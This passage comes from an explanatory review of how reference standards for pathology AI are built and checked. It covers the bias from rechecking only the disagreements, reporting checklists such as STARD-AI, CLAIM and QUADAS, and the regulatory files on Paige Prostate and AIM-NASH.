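Researchers can also repeat their main analysis with the excluded cases put back. Baltay and colleagues did this for knee X-rays with doubtful signs of arthritis, and their main conclusion did not change.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

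In discrepant resolution, researchers re-examine the cases where the AI and the reference standard disagree, correct the labels where necessary and recalculate the AI's accuracy. They leave the other cases unchanged.

Consider the same 1,000 biopsies and the same AI, with a reference that is 95% sensitive and 98% specific. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 121 biopsies. The effect of a re-review depends on who does it:

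| What happens to the disagreements | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody re-reviews them | 83.8% | 89.0% |
| A flawless reviewer settles them | 90.5% | 90.2% |
| The reviewer adopts the AI's answer in half and keeps the old label in the rest | 92.8% | 94.3% |
| The reviewer adopts the AI's answer in half and is right about the rest | 95.9% | 94.9% |

With a flawless reviewer, both figures come close to the true 90%. They are still slightly too high because the AI and the reference miss the same cancer and share an average of 1.6 false alarms, and nobody rechecks those cases.

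Reviewers who see the AI's answer and sometimes defer to it inflate the figures. The reviewer in the third row adds no knowledge, because deciding each disagreement by coin toss would give the same result on average. The FDA also notes that even a coin toss improves the apparent agreement. This is because every disagreement counts against the AI before the re-review, while afterwards some count in its favour and no case can move the other way.

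A flawless reviewer is not enough if the AI repeats the reference's mistakes:

| Share of the reference's errors the AI repeats | Sensitivity before re-review | Sensitivity after flawless re-review of disagreements | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 83.8% | 90.5% | 90% |
| Half | 88.8% | 92.6% | 90% |
| All | 95.1% | 95.1% | 90% |

In the bottom row, the AI and the reference disagree on 74 biopsies, and the reference is right about all of them. The reviewer therefore changes no labels, and the false 95.1% remains. A reader might even find it more convincing because an expert has confirmed all the disputed labels.

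FDA's guidance calls discrepant resolution "a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect comparator. In its example of 220 subjects, rechecking the nine disagreements and revising the table raises overall agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, although the new test is correct for only 96.4% of subjects. The revised table gives a sensitivity of 45/46 (97.8%), but the true sensitivity is 44/51 (86.3%).

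FDA further objects that the revised labels have no clear meaning, because some come from the comparator and others from the recheck. It also objects that the new test's results help decide which labels are rechecked, and so influence the standard used to judge the test. FDA says it knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, even with a perfect recheck.

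The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* also reports that statisticians typically advise against the method because it gives biased estimates, but it remains in use. In *Multicenter evaluation of the Idylla IDH1-2 Mutation Assay Kit*, published in 2026, when two tests for IDH mutations disagreed, the researchers looked for a result from a third method and included any they found in the final analysis. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* shows a better practice. Its researchers investigated the disagreements and published their findings, but calculated the test's performance from the original, unresolved results.

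### Two prostate studies

The Yale study initially found 80 disagreements between Paige Prostate and the original diagnoses. After the researchers dealt with these, the program's sensitivity rose from 90.6% to 97.7% and its specificity from 97.6% to 99.3%.

Nearly all of the gain in sensitivity came from decisions about the scans. Of the 46 apparent misses, the researchers excluded the 16 bad scans and counted another 19 as correct because the scanned section contained no cancer or atypia. The original pathologist had examined three stained sections of each core, while the program received only one. Counting those 19 as correct is fair when measuring how well the program reads a slide, but not when measuring how many diseased cores it would find from a single section.

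The gain in specificity came from changing labels. Two pathologists, blinded to both earlier readings, re-read the 34 cores that the program had called suspicious and the original pathologist had not. At least one of them saw atypical glands in 16 cores, and the researchers counted the program as right on those. The same pathologists then reviewed the remaining disagreements, this time with the program's area of concern highlighted, and moved six more cores into the "atypical" group. This unblinded step raised specificity only slightly, from about 98.8% to 99.3%.

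Perincheri and colleagues mixed 30 randomly chosen cores into the blinded re-reading so that the pathologists would not know which cores were in dispute. These controls also give some indication of what rechecking the undisputed cores might have found. One pathologist considered one of the 22 benign controls atypical, and a single reading of that kind was enough to change the label of a disputed core. If one in 22 of the roughly 1,370 cores counted as correct negatives were relabeled this way, the program would have about 62 more misses and a sensitivity of about 86%. A single core is very weak evidence for that figure, but the calculation shows how much the 97.7% sensitivity depends on labels that nobody rechecked.

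da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system*, tested the same program on biopsies from 100 patients in Brazil. They compared it with the consensus of two pathologists for 579 biopsy samples. Where the program and the consensus agreed, the researchers took the answer as true. For the 42 disagreements, the laboratory cut new sections and stained them with IHC.

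The program called three of the disputed samples benign, and two of these contained cancer. Only the program called the other 39 suspicious. Of these, 11 contained cancer or a lesion that needed follow-up, 27 were benign, and one resulted from a transcription error. The corrections raised the program's sensitivity from about 98% to 99% and its specificity from about 91% to 93%, so discrepant resolution made little difference here.

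These researchers also used IHC to check 113 randomly selected slides on which the program and all the pathologists had agreed, and it confirmed every diagnosis. This is much better evidence than the Yale study provides, but the program and the pathologists could still have made the same mistakes on other slides. With no errors in 113 slides, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, or higher still because the slides came from only 20 patients. If 10 of the 376 samples that both the program and the pathologists considered benign had contained cancer, the program's sensitivity would be 94% instead of 99%.

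Both studies had authors employed by Paige, the program's maker, which has more reason to question the disagreements than the agreements.

A study can avoid the problem by establishing all the labels before anyone compares them with the AI's results. In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, two specialists in urological pathology labelled all 150 test slides and resolved disagreements by consensus. The AI correctly classified all 109 slides with cancer and 38 of the 41 benign slides. The specialists may have made mistakes, but they followed the same procedure whether or not the AI's result matched their label.

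### What happens when the agreements get a second look

In *A Data-Centric Framework for Intraoperative Fluorescence Lifetime Imaging for Glioma Surgical Guidance*, Anbunesan, Hassan and colleagues (2026) had a pathologist re-read both kinds of case. Their AI uses how long tissue glows after a laser pulse to estimate how densely tumour cells have infiltrated the edge of a glioma. A neuropathologist had graded the biopsies from 192 such sites, and the AI's measurements covered hundreds of points at each site.

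The researchers flagged 12 sites where the AI confidently contradicted the label at more than 70% of the points. They also picked 11 control sites where this happened at fewer than 30% of the points. The same neuropathologist then regraded all 23 sites without seeing the AI's predictions.

| | Labels changed | AI's accuracy with old labels | AI's accuracy with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged sites | 6 of 12 | 60.4% | 70.0% |
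| Control sites | 4 of 11 | 92.0% | 86.5% |

Anbunesan and colleagues conclude that re-review corrects mistakes at flagged sites but does harm where the labels were already sound. They add that most changes at control sites were between the lowest grades, changes that matter little to a surgeon.

Another explanation is that the neuropathologist was equally inconsistent in both groups. The difference between 6 of 12 and 4 of 11 could easily be due to chance. The researchers chose flagged sites where the AI's output differed from the label and controls where it matched, so random label changes would tend to raise the AI's measured accuracy at the flagged sites and lower it at the controls. The opposite effects on accuracy therefore don't show that the new labels were better in one group and worse in the other.

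Updating only the flagged labels would raise the AI's accuracy across the 23 sites from 75.5% to 80.5%. Updating both groups would raise it to 77.9%, about half the gain. Even this smaller gain overstates the benefit for the whole collection if the flagged sites were a small minority of the 192.

### How many agreements to recheck

The remedy for disputed cases is the same as for untested ones. Researchers send all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements for re-review, then weight each group according to the fraction sampled. FDA accepts this design if the recheck uses a true reference standard. The reviewers must not know which cases are disputed, so the researchers mix the two groups and hide the earlier answers.

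Take the hardest version of the 1,000 biopsies, in which the AI repeats all of the reference's errors. The two agree that 196 are positive, of which 16 are actually benign, and that 730 are negative, of which 10 are actually cancers. Suppose the researchers recheck all 74 disagreements, 50 of the agreed positives and some of the agreed negatives. Tang and colleagues' approach, extended to these groups, gives the following precision for an estimated sensitivity of 90%:

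| Agreed negatives rechecked | Hidden cancers found, on average | 95% confidence interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 73 | 1 | 78% to 96% |
| 170 | 2.3 | 84% to 94% |
| 365 | 5 | 87% to 93% |

The researchers would have to recheck 294 biopsies, including 170 agreed negatives, to estimate the sensitivity to within about five percentage points. This is less than a third of the collection, but four times the number of disagreements. There would still be a 7% chance that the 170 agreed negatives included none of the 10 hidden cancers, in which case the estimated sensitivity would be close to 95%.

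Researchers may be able to use a smaller sample if they can predict where the missed cancers are. They could start with a small random sample and, if most missed cancers are on slides with AI scores just below the cut-off, take more of the remaining sample from that group. Each group would then need its own weight in the analysis. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, this kind of adjustment made the estimates more precise when missed cases clustered in high-risk groups, but helped little when the risk score was a poor predictor.

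The recheck can reveal a shared error only if it uses better evidence than the original label did, such as new sections, IHC or sequencing.

### When to recheck the disagreements anyway

Re-reviewing only the disagreements can't give a valid accuracy figure, but it may matter to the patients. In Brazil, it led to more serious diagnoses for four men whose cancer the pathologists had missed. The tumours were small and low-grade, but doctors would want to know about them.

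Rechecking disputed cases can also show developers what to fix. Of the 27 false alarms in that study, 14 were atrophy, the shrunken benign glands that can resemble cancer. Rechecking can also uncover clerical mistakes, such as the transcription error. If the recheck uses a true reference standard, it can show whether the AI or the original label was right more often in the disputed cases, but not how accurate either was overall. FDA recommends publishing such results next to the original table, without altering it.

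## Reporting a reference standard and judging someone else's

Readers can tell whether researchers rechecked cases selectively, or let a panel see the AI's answers, only if the researchers describe what they did. Authors can follow published checklists of what to report, and reviewers have separate tools for judging how far to trust a result. Regulators examine longer files and publish parts of them.

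### What authors should report

STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) is a checklist for studies that compare a test with a reference standard. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, adapted the 2015 version to AI after consulting more than 240 people. They added or changed 18 items. *AUDIT-AI*, a protocol for testing software that detects AI-written text, paraphrases all 40 items in the new list. Those on the reference standard itself are the same as in 2015. Authors should:

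- describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, and explain why they chose it;
- give its cut-offs or categories, and say which ones they fixed in advance;
- say whether the people who applied it had clinical information or the AI's results;
- explain how they handled indeterminate and missing results;
- report the time between the AI's test and the reference test, and any treatment in between.

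A new item covers who labelled the data, what expertise they had and what procedure they followed. Another covers whether the researchers stored the AI's outputs so that others can audit them.

CLAIM, the imaging checklist by Tejani and colleagues, has five items on the reference standard and goes into more detail about the people who make the labels. Authors should report the number of labellers, their qualifications, and the instructions and training they received. For subjective grades, authors should give the labellers an atlas of examples and make it available to readers. Authors should also report any software that extracted labels from reports, how much the labellers disagreed with each other and with themselves, and how the differences were resolved. They should discuss the likely errors of their chosen standard.

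The College of American Pathologists' paper *Recommendations for performance evaluation of machine learning in pathology* (Hanna, Olson and colleagues, 2024) is for laboratories that want to use an AI, and covers the whole process from risk assessment to staff training. A summary in CAP Today, *Recommendations for evaluating performance of machine learning in pathology* (2024), says that laboratories should test a model on local data before using it on patients, with diverse real-world cases and "appropriate reference standards". The College published the recommendations as a concept paper, not a formal guideline. Hanna told the University of Pittsburgh that there were too few peer-reviewed validation studies of models in clinical use to support a guideline.

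### What reviewers check

Systematic reviewers usually judge accuracy studies with the QUADAS tool. In the 2011 version, QUADAS-2, they ask whether the reference standard is likely to classify the disease correctly and whether the people who applied it knew the index test's result. They also check that the interval between the two tests was suitable, that every patient got the same reference standard, and that the analysis included all patients.

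QUADAS-3 replaced QUADAS-2 in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers now rate each accuracy estimate separately rather than the whole study. This suits pathology AI well because one study can report estimates that deserve different ratings. The Yale study of Paige Prostate, for example, gave one sensitivity before the researchers dealt with the disagreements and a higher one afterwards.

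Reviewers also begin by describing an ideal trial, then compare the real study with it. For an AI that names brain tumours during surgery, the ideal trial might enrol every eligible patient and give each one a full integrated diagnosis, made by people who had not seen the AI's answer. Another change listed in *QUADAS-3* (Rutjes, 2026) is a new "Analysis" section, which replaces the one on patient flow and timing.

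The two checklists and QUADAS-2 overlap less than one might expect:

| Information about the reference standard | STARD-AI | CLAIM 2024 | QUADAS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method | Yes | Yes | Reviewer judges whether it is likely to be right |
| Who applied it | Yes | Yes, with numbers and training | No |
| Whether they knew the AI's answers | Yes | No separate item | Yes |
| How much the readers disagreed | No separate item | Yes | No |
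| Time between the two tests | Yes | No separate item | Yes |
| Whether every case got the same reference test | No separate item | No separate item | Yes |

An author who follows only CLAIM could leave out blinding, and one who follows only STARD-AI could leave out disagreement between readers. None of the three has a separate item on how much tissue the laboratory cut, whether the same pathologists labelled the training and test cases, or whether anyone rechecked cases on which the AI and the reference agreed, and none sets a minimum number of readers.

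STARD-AI and CLAIM are also only about reporting. Researchers who used one unblinded pathologist could tick every relevant item by saying so.

A paper can tell readers most of what they need to know about its reference standard in one paragraph. In *Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, a study of breast biopsies, two pathologists checked each original diagnosis with access to the report. Separately, two breast specialists who had not seen the original diagnosis read the H&E slides and could ask for IHC. Any disagreement went to another experienced pathologist, who read the slide without knowing the earlier answers, and the majority decided. The description is still slightly ambiguous because it refers to agreement between "both study pathologists" when there were four.

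### How often studies meet the criteria

In *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* (2024), McGenity and colleagues applied QUADAS-2 to 100 studies of AI on whole-slide images. In the 48 studies they could combine, the average sensitivity was 96.3% and the average specificity was 93.3%. But 99 of the 100 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias, or doubtful relevance to practice, in at least one area. In many, it was unclear how the researchers had chosen the cases or separated the training and test data.

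A single unclear answer is enough to put a study in that 99%, and an answer may be unclear only because the authors left something out. The figure therefore means that a reader could rarely rule out a problem from the published paper, not that nearly all the accuracy figures are wrong.

The earlier review *Artificial intelligence as a tool for diagnosis in digital pathology* found that only a few studies used test slides from outside the developers' own data. Few had several pathologists label the same slides, so most could not measure how much their labels depended on which pathologist assigned them.

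An author's statement that a study follows a checklist is weak evidence that it does. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* describes a review of 118 papers that cited the CLAIM checklist in this way. Only 12 supplied a completed checklist, and 70 mentioned some adherence without proof. When the reviewers checked the claims item by item, an average of 81% were valid.

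### What regulators have accepted

FDA authorised Paige Prostate in September 2021. The agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, describes a test on 728 biopsy slides, each from a different patient. The label "cancer" or "benign" came from the original pathology reports of one US centre. The software also had to mark the most suspicious spot on each slide it flagged, so three other pathologists outlined the cancer on cropped images. They worked independently and did not see the software's results.

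The program detected 294 of 311 cancers (94.5%) and classified 392 of 417 benign slides as benign (94.0%). It called nine of the missed cancers benign. On the other eight slides, it reported cancer but marked the wrong place, which counted as a miss. Without the location requirement, its sensitivity would have been 302/311, or 97.1%.

According to its announcement, FDA also considered a study in which 16 pathologists examined 527 slide images, 171 of them with cancer. Their average sensitivity rose by 7.3 percentage points when they used the software. More than half of the slides came from 156 outside laboratories, but Innolitics notes that the same US centre had diagnosed all of them.

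A smaller part of the file shows how a program's answer can change while the label stays the same. Technicians scanned 36 benign slides on three scanners, and the program wrongly flagged one, two and four of them respectively. These seven errors involved six slides, so the program's answer on each of the six must have differed between scanners. In *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?* (Allerton, 2026), Nathan Silberman, lead author of new recommendations from the Digital Pathology Association, advises laboratories to validate the scanner and the AI separately, checking the scanner for image quality and the AI against a clinical reference standard.

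In one study of a later pathology program, which FDA cleared as K241232, the original reports could not have served as the reference. Innolitics reports that all 347 cases in that study had an initial diagnosis of benign, so if those diagnoses had been the standard, every cancer the program found would have counted as a false positive. Such cases are a good test of whether a program catches cancers that pathologists missed, but they can't show how well it detects the ones pathologists readily see. A second study had 396 positive and 376 negative slides. In the program's laboratory tests, "GT pathologists" (GT for ground truth) set the labels, and Innolitics notes that the number of these pathologists is not explicitly stated.

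Some authorised software needs a different kind of reference. ArteraAI Prostate, which FDA authorised in July 2025 according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN240068*, analyses images to estimate a patient's prognosis, and only the later course of the disease can show whether that estimate was right.

AIM-NASH scores liver biopsies in drug trials for MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. It gives separate scores for fat, inflammation, swollen liver cells ("ballooning") and scarring. The European Medicines Agency accepted it in 2025, in the agency's first qualification opinion on an AI-based method (*EMA qualifies first artificial intelligence tool to diagnose inflammatory liver disease (MASH)*). The FDA qualified it for drug trials in December 2025.

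The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes a reference standard in which two central readers scored each biopsy and a third settled disagreements, as is usual in NASH trials. The developer, PathAI, compared AIM-NASH and individual pathologists with this panel using weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. AIM-NASH agreed with the panel better than the individual pathologists did on inflammation and ballooning, and at least about as well on fat and scarring.

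| Reference | Who set it | What they saw | How they settled disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paige Prostate, cancer or benign | Pathologists at one US centre | Whatever they had for the routine diagnosis | One report per case, so no procedure |
| Paige Prostate, location | Three other pathologists | Cropped images, without the program's results | Combined the outlines of at least two |
| AIM-NASH | Two central readers | Stained biopsy slides | A third reader decided |

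The AIM-NASH result shows agreement with a panel, which is a reasonable test for a tool meant to do the panel's job, but it doesn't show that the panel's scores were right. PathAI trained the model on scores from 10 liver specialists, estimating each one's tendency to score high or low and removing it from the final output. A model built this way should agree more closely with a consensus than a typical individual does.

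The European Medicines Agency was more concerned about how AIM-NASH is used in practice. A pathologist whose score is within one point of AIM-NASH's accepts the AI's score, and if the two differ by two points, the slide goes to a second pathologist. Ballooning has only three grades (0 to 2), so the accepted score can differ from the pathologist's own by half the scale. In a drug trial, these scores help determine whether the drug worked. The agency advises drug developers to check whether a drug's apparent effect differs between slides scored mainly by the AI and slides scored by people. It also notes that all the validation data came from the United States.

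### Twelve questions for a reader

These questions follow the order in which a reader is likely to meet the answers in a paper:

| | Question | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What was the AI meant to detect, and per slide or per patient? | Accuracy per slide supports a claim about patients |
| 2 | What supplied the correct answer? | The paper says only "ground truth" or "expert diagnosis" |
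| 3 | What evidence lay behind it? | The AI and the experts both had one H&E slide, for a disease defined by its DNA |
| 4 | Who made the diagnoses? | No numbers or specialties, or only the developer's staff |
| 5 | Could they see the AI's output? | They corrected the AI's suggestions |
| 6 | Who labelled the training cases? | The same people or institution |
| 7 | How did they settle disagreements? | Two readers and no rule, or no figure for disagreement |
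| 8 | Did every case get the same reference test? | Extra stains only where the AI reported cancer |
| 9 | Which cases did the researchers leave out? | No count, or "equivocal cases excluded" |
| 10 | Where did the doubtful cases go? | All into one category, with no second calculation |
| 11 | Did any labels change after the AI's results were known? | A recheck of the disagreements only |
| 12 | How far could errors in the reference move the result? | A confidence interval is the only sign of uncertainty |

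A single warning sign is seldom a reason to dismiss a study. Questions 5, 6 and 11 deserve the most weight because the problems they cover tend to raise the AI's score, whereas careless labelling unrelated to the AI usually lowers it.

### The questions applied to Paige Prostate

FDA's file on Paige Prostate is detailed enough to try the list on. The answers below are for the 728-slide test.

1. The target was cancer on a slide, with its location. The 94.5% is therefore not the share of patients with cancer whom the program would identify, since most patients have several slides.
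2. The archived report supplied the slide label. The file states this plainly.
3. The original pathologists could examine the rest of the biopsy and order stains, so they may have had better evidence than the program. However, a report can describe cancer that is absent from the particular section that was scanned, as happened with 19 cores at Yale.
4. Pathologists at one centre wrote the reports, but the account of the test doesn't give their number or experience. It does give the qualifications of the three who outlined the cancers, one of whom specialised in urological pathology.
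5. The reports came from the archive, so their authors presumably had no AI output. The three pathologists who drew the outlines did not see the program's results.
6. This is the clearest sign of trouble. The developers trained the program on slides labelled from the same centre's reports. No patient appeared in both the training and the test data, and 409 of the 728 test slides came from 217 outside sites, but the centre's pathologists had diagnosed those slides too. The program could therefore have learned their habitual mistakes.
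7. Each slide had one diagnosis, so the study could not measure disagreement about whether cancer was present. For location, combining outlines from at least two pathologists gave the program a larger target than requiring all three to overlap.
8. Every slide got the same kind of label.
9. The researchers began with 847 slides and dropped 119 because they came from patients already in the set. This is a sound reason, and the count is clear. They also chose the cancers so that nearly half were 0.5 mm or smaller, which probably made the test harder than routine work.
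10. Eleven slides had suspicious glands that fell short of a cancer diagnosis, and the researchers counted them as cancer. Leaving them out would give a sensitivity between 94.3% and 98.0%, depending on how many the program had detected. Counting them as benign could lower the specificity to 91.6%.
11. The calculation used the original labels throughout. The three pathologists received images only from slides on which the program and the report agreed, so their outlines could turn a correct answer into an error, but never the reverse.
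12. The file gives confidence intervals but no error rate for the reports. Suppose eight of the 417 benign slides actually contained a small cancer. The program's sensitivity would be 92.2% if it had missed all eight and 94.7% if it had found them all.

The answers are good on most points, and better than those in many published papers. The main weakness is that one centre's diagnoses were used for both training and testing. Tests against other pathologists' diagnoses, such as those at Yale and in Brazil, can help, but more slides from the same source would not fix the problem.

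Shared habits could also affect the reader study. All 16 pathologists were scored against the same labels with and without the program, so random label errors would affect both conditions. But if the program had learned the centre's habits, pathologists who followed its advice would move towards that centre's diagnoses, which could explain part of the 7.3-point gain.

### Sharing one reference among developers

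Nobody can rank the products in these files by their published accuracy, because each developer used its own cases and its own reference standard. One remedy is a shared set of slides labelled by people with no stake in any of the models. Developers could split the cost of better evidence, such as several readers and molecular tests for every case, and regulators could examine the labels once instead of once per product.

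Few such collections exist. Friends of Cancer Research describe a lack of robust public data sets, and *Unleashing the potential of AI for pathology* warns that developers therefore test on whatever data they can get, which may not represent real patients. The Digital PATH Project showed part of the benefit of such a collection by running ten HER2 models on the same slides, although it had no reference standard to score them against.

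The FDA-led project on tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes is meant to provide both slides and labels. FDA says it fills a gap, since there are few examples of reference standards built from pathologists' annotations. The team is using an FDA programme that qualifies tools for developing medical devices. If FDA qualifies the data, any developer could use them in an application to the agency, according to *Report on computational assessment of Tumor Infiltrating Lymphocytes*.

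A shared set becomes less useful as developers repeatedly test models on it. Suppose 50 teams each submit a model that is truly 90% accurate, and the set has 500 cases. If chance affects each score independently, the best of the 50 will score about 93%, and its developer will probably publish that figure. A single team can produce the same effect by testing 50 versions of its model and keeping the best one. Developers who can see the labels may also tune their models to match them, even where the labels are wrong.

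The strictest protection is to test each finished model once, on slides its developers have never seen. The organisers can keep the slides and labels on their own computers, run the models there, limit the number of attempts and return only the final score. They can also replace some of the cases each year. Keeping the slides private makes it harder for outsiders to find labelling errors like those in CAMELYON, which other pathologists found because they could examine the slides. Publishing each batch of cases after retiring it would let outsiders check the labels without giving developers the answers to the current test.
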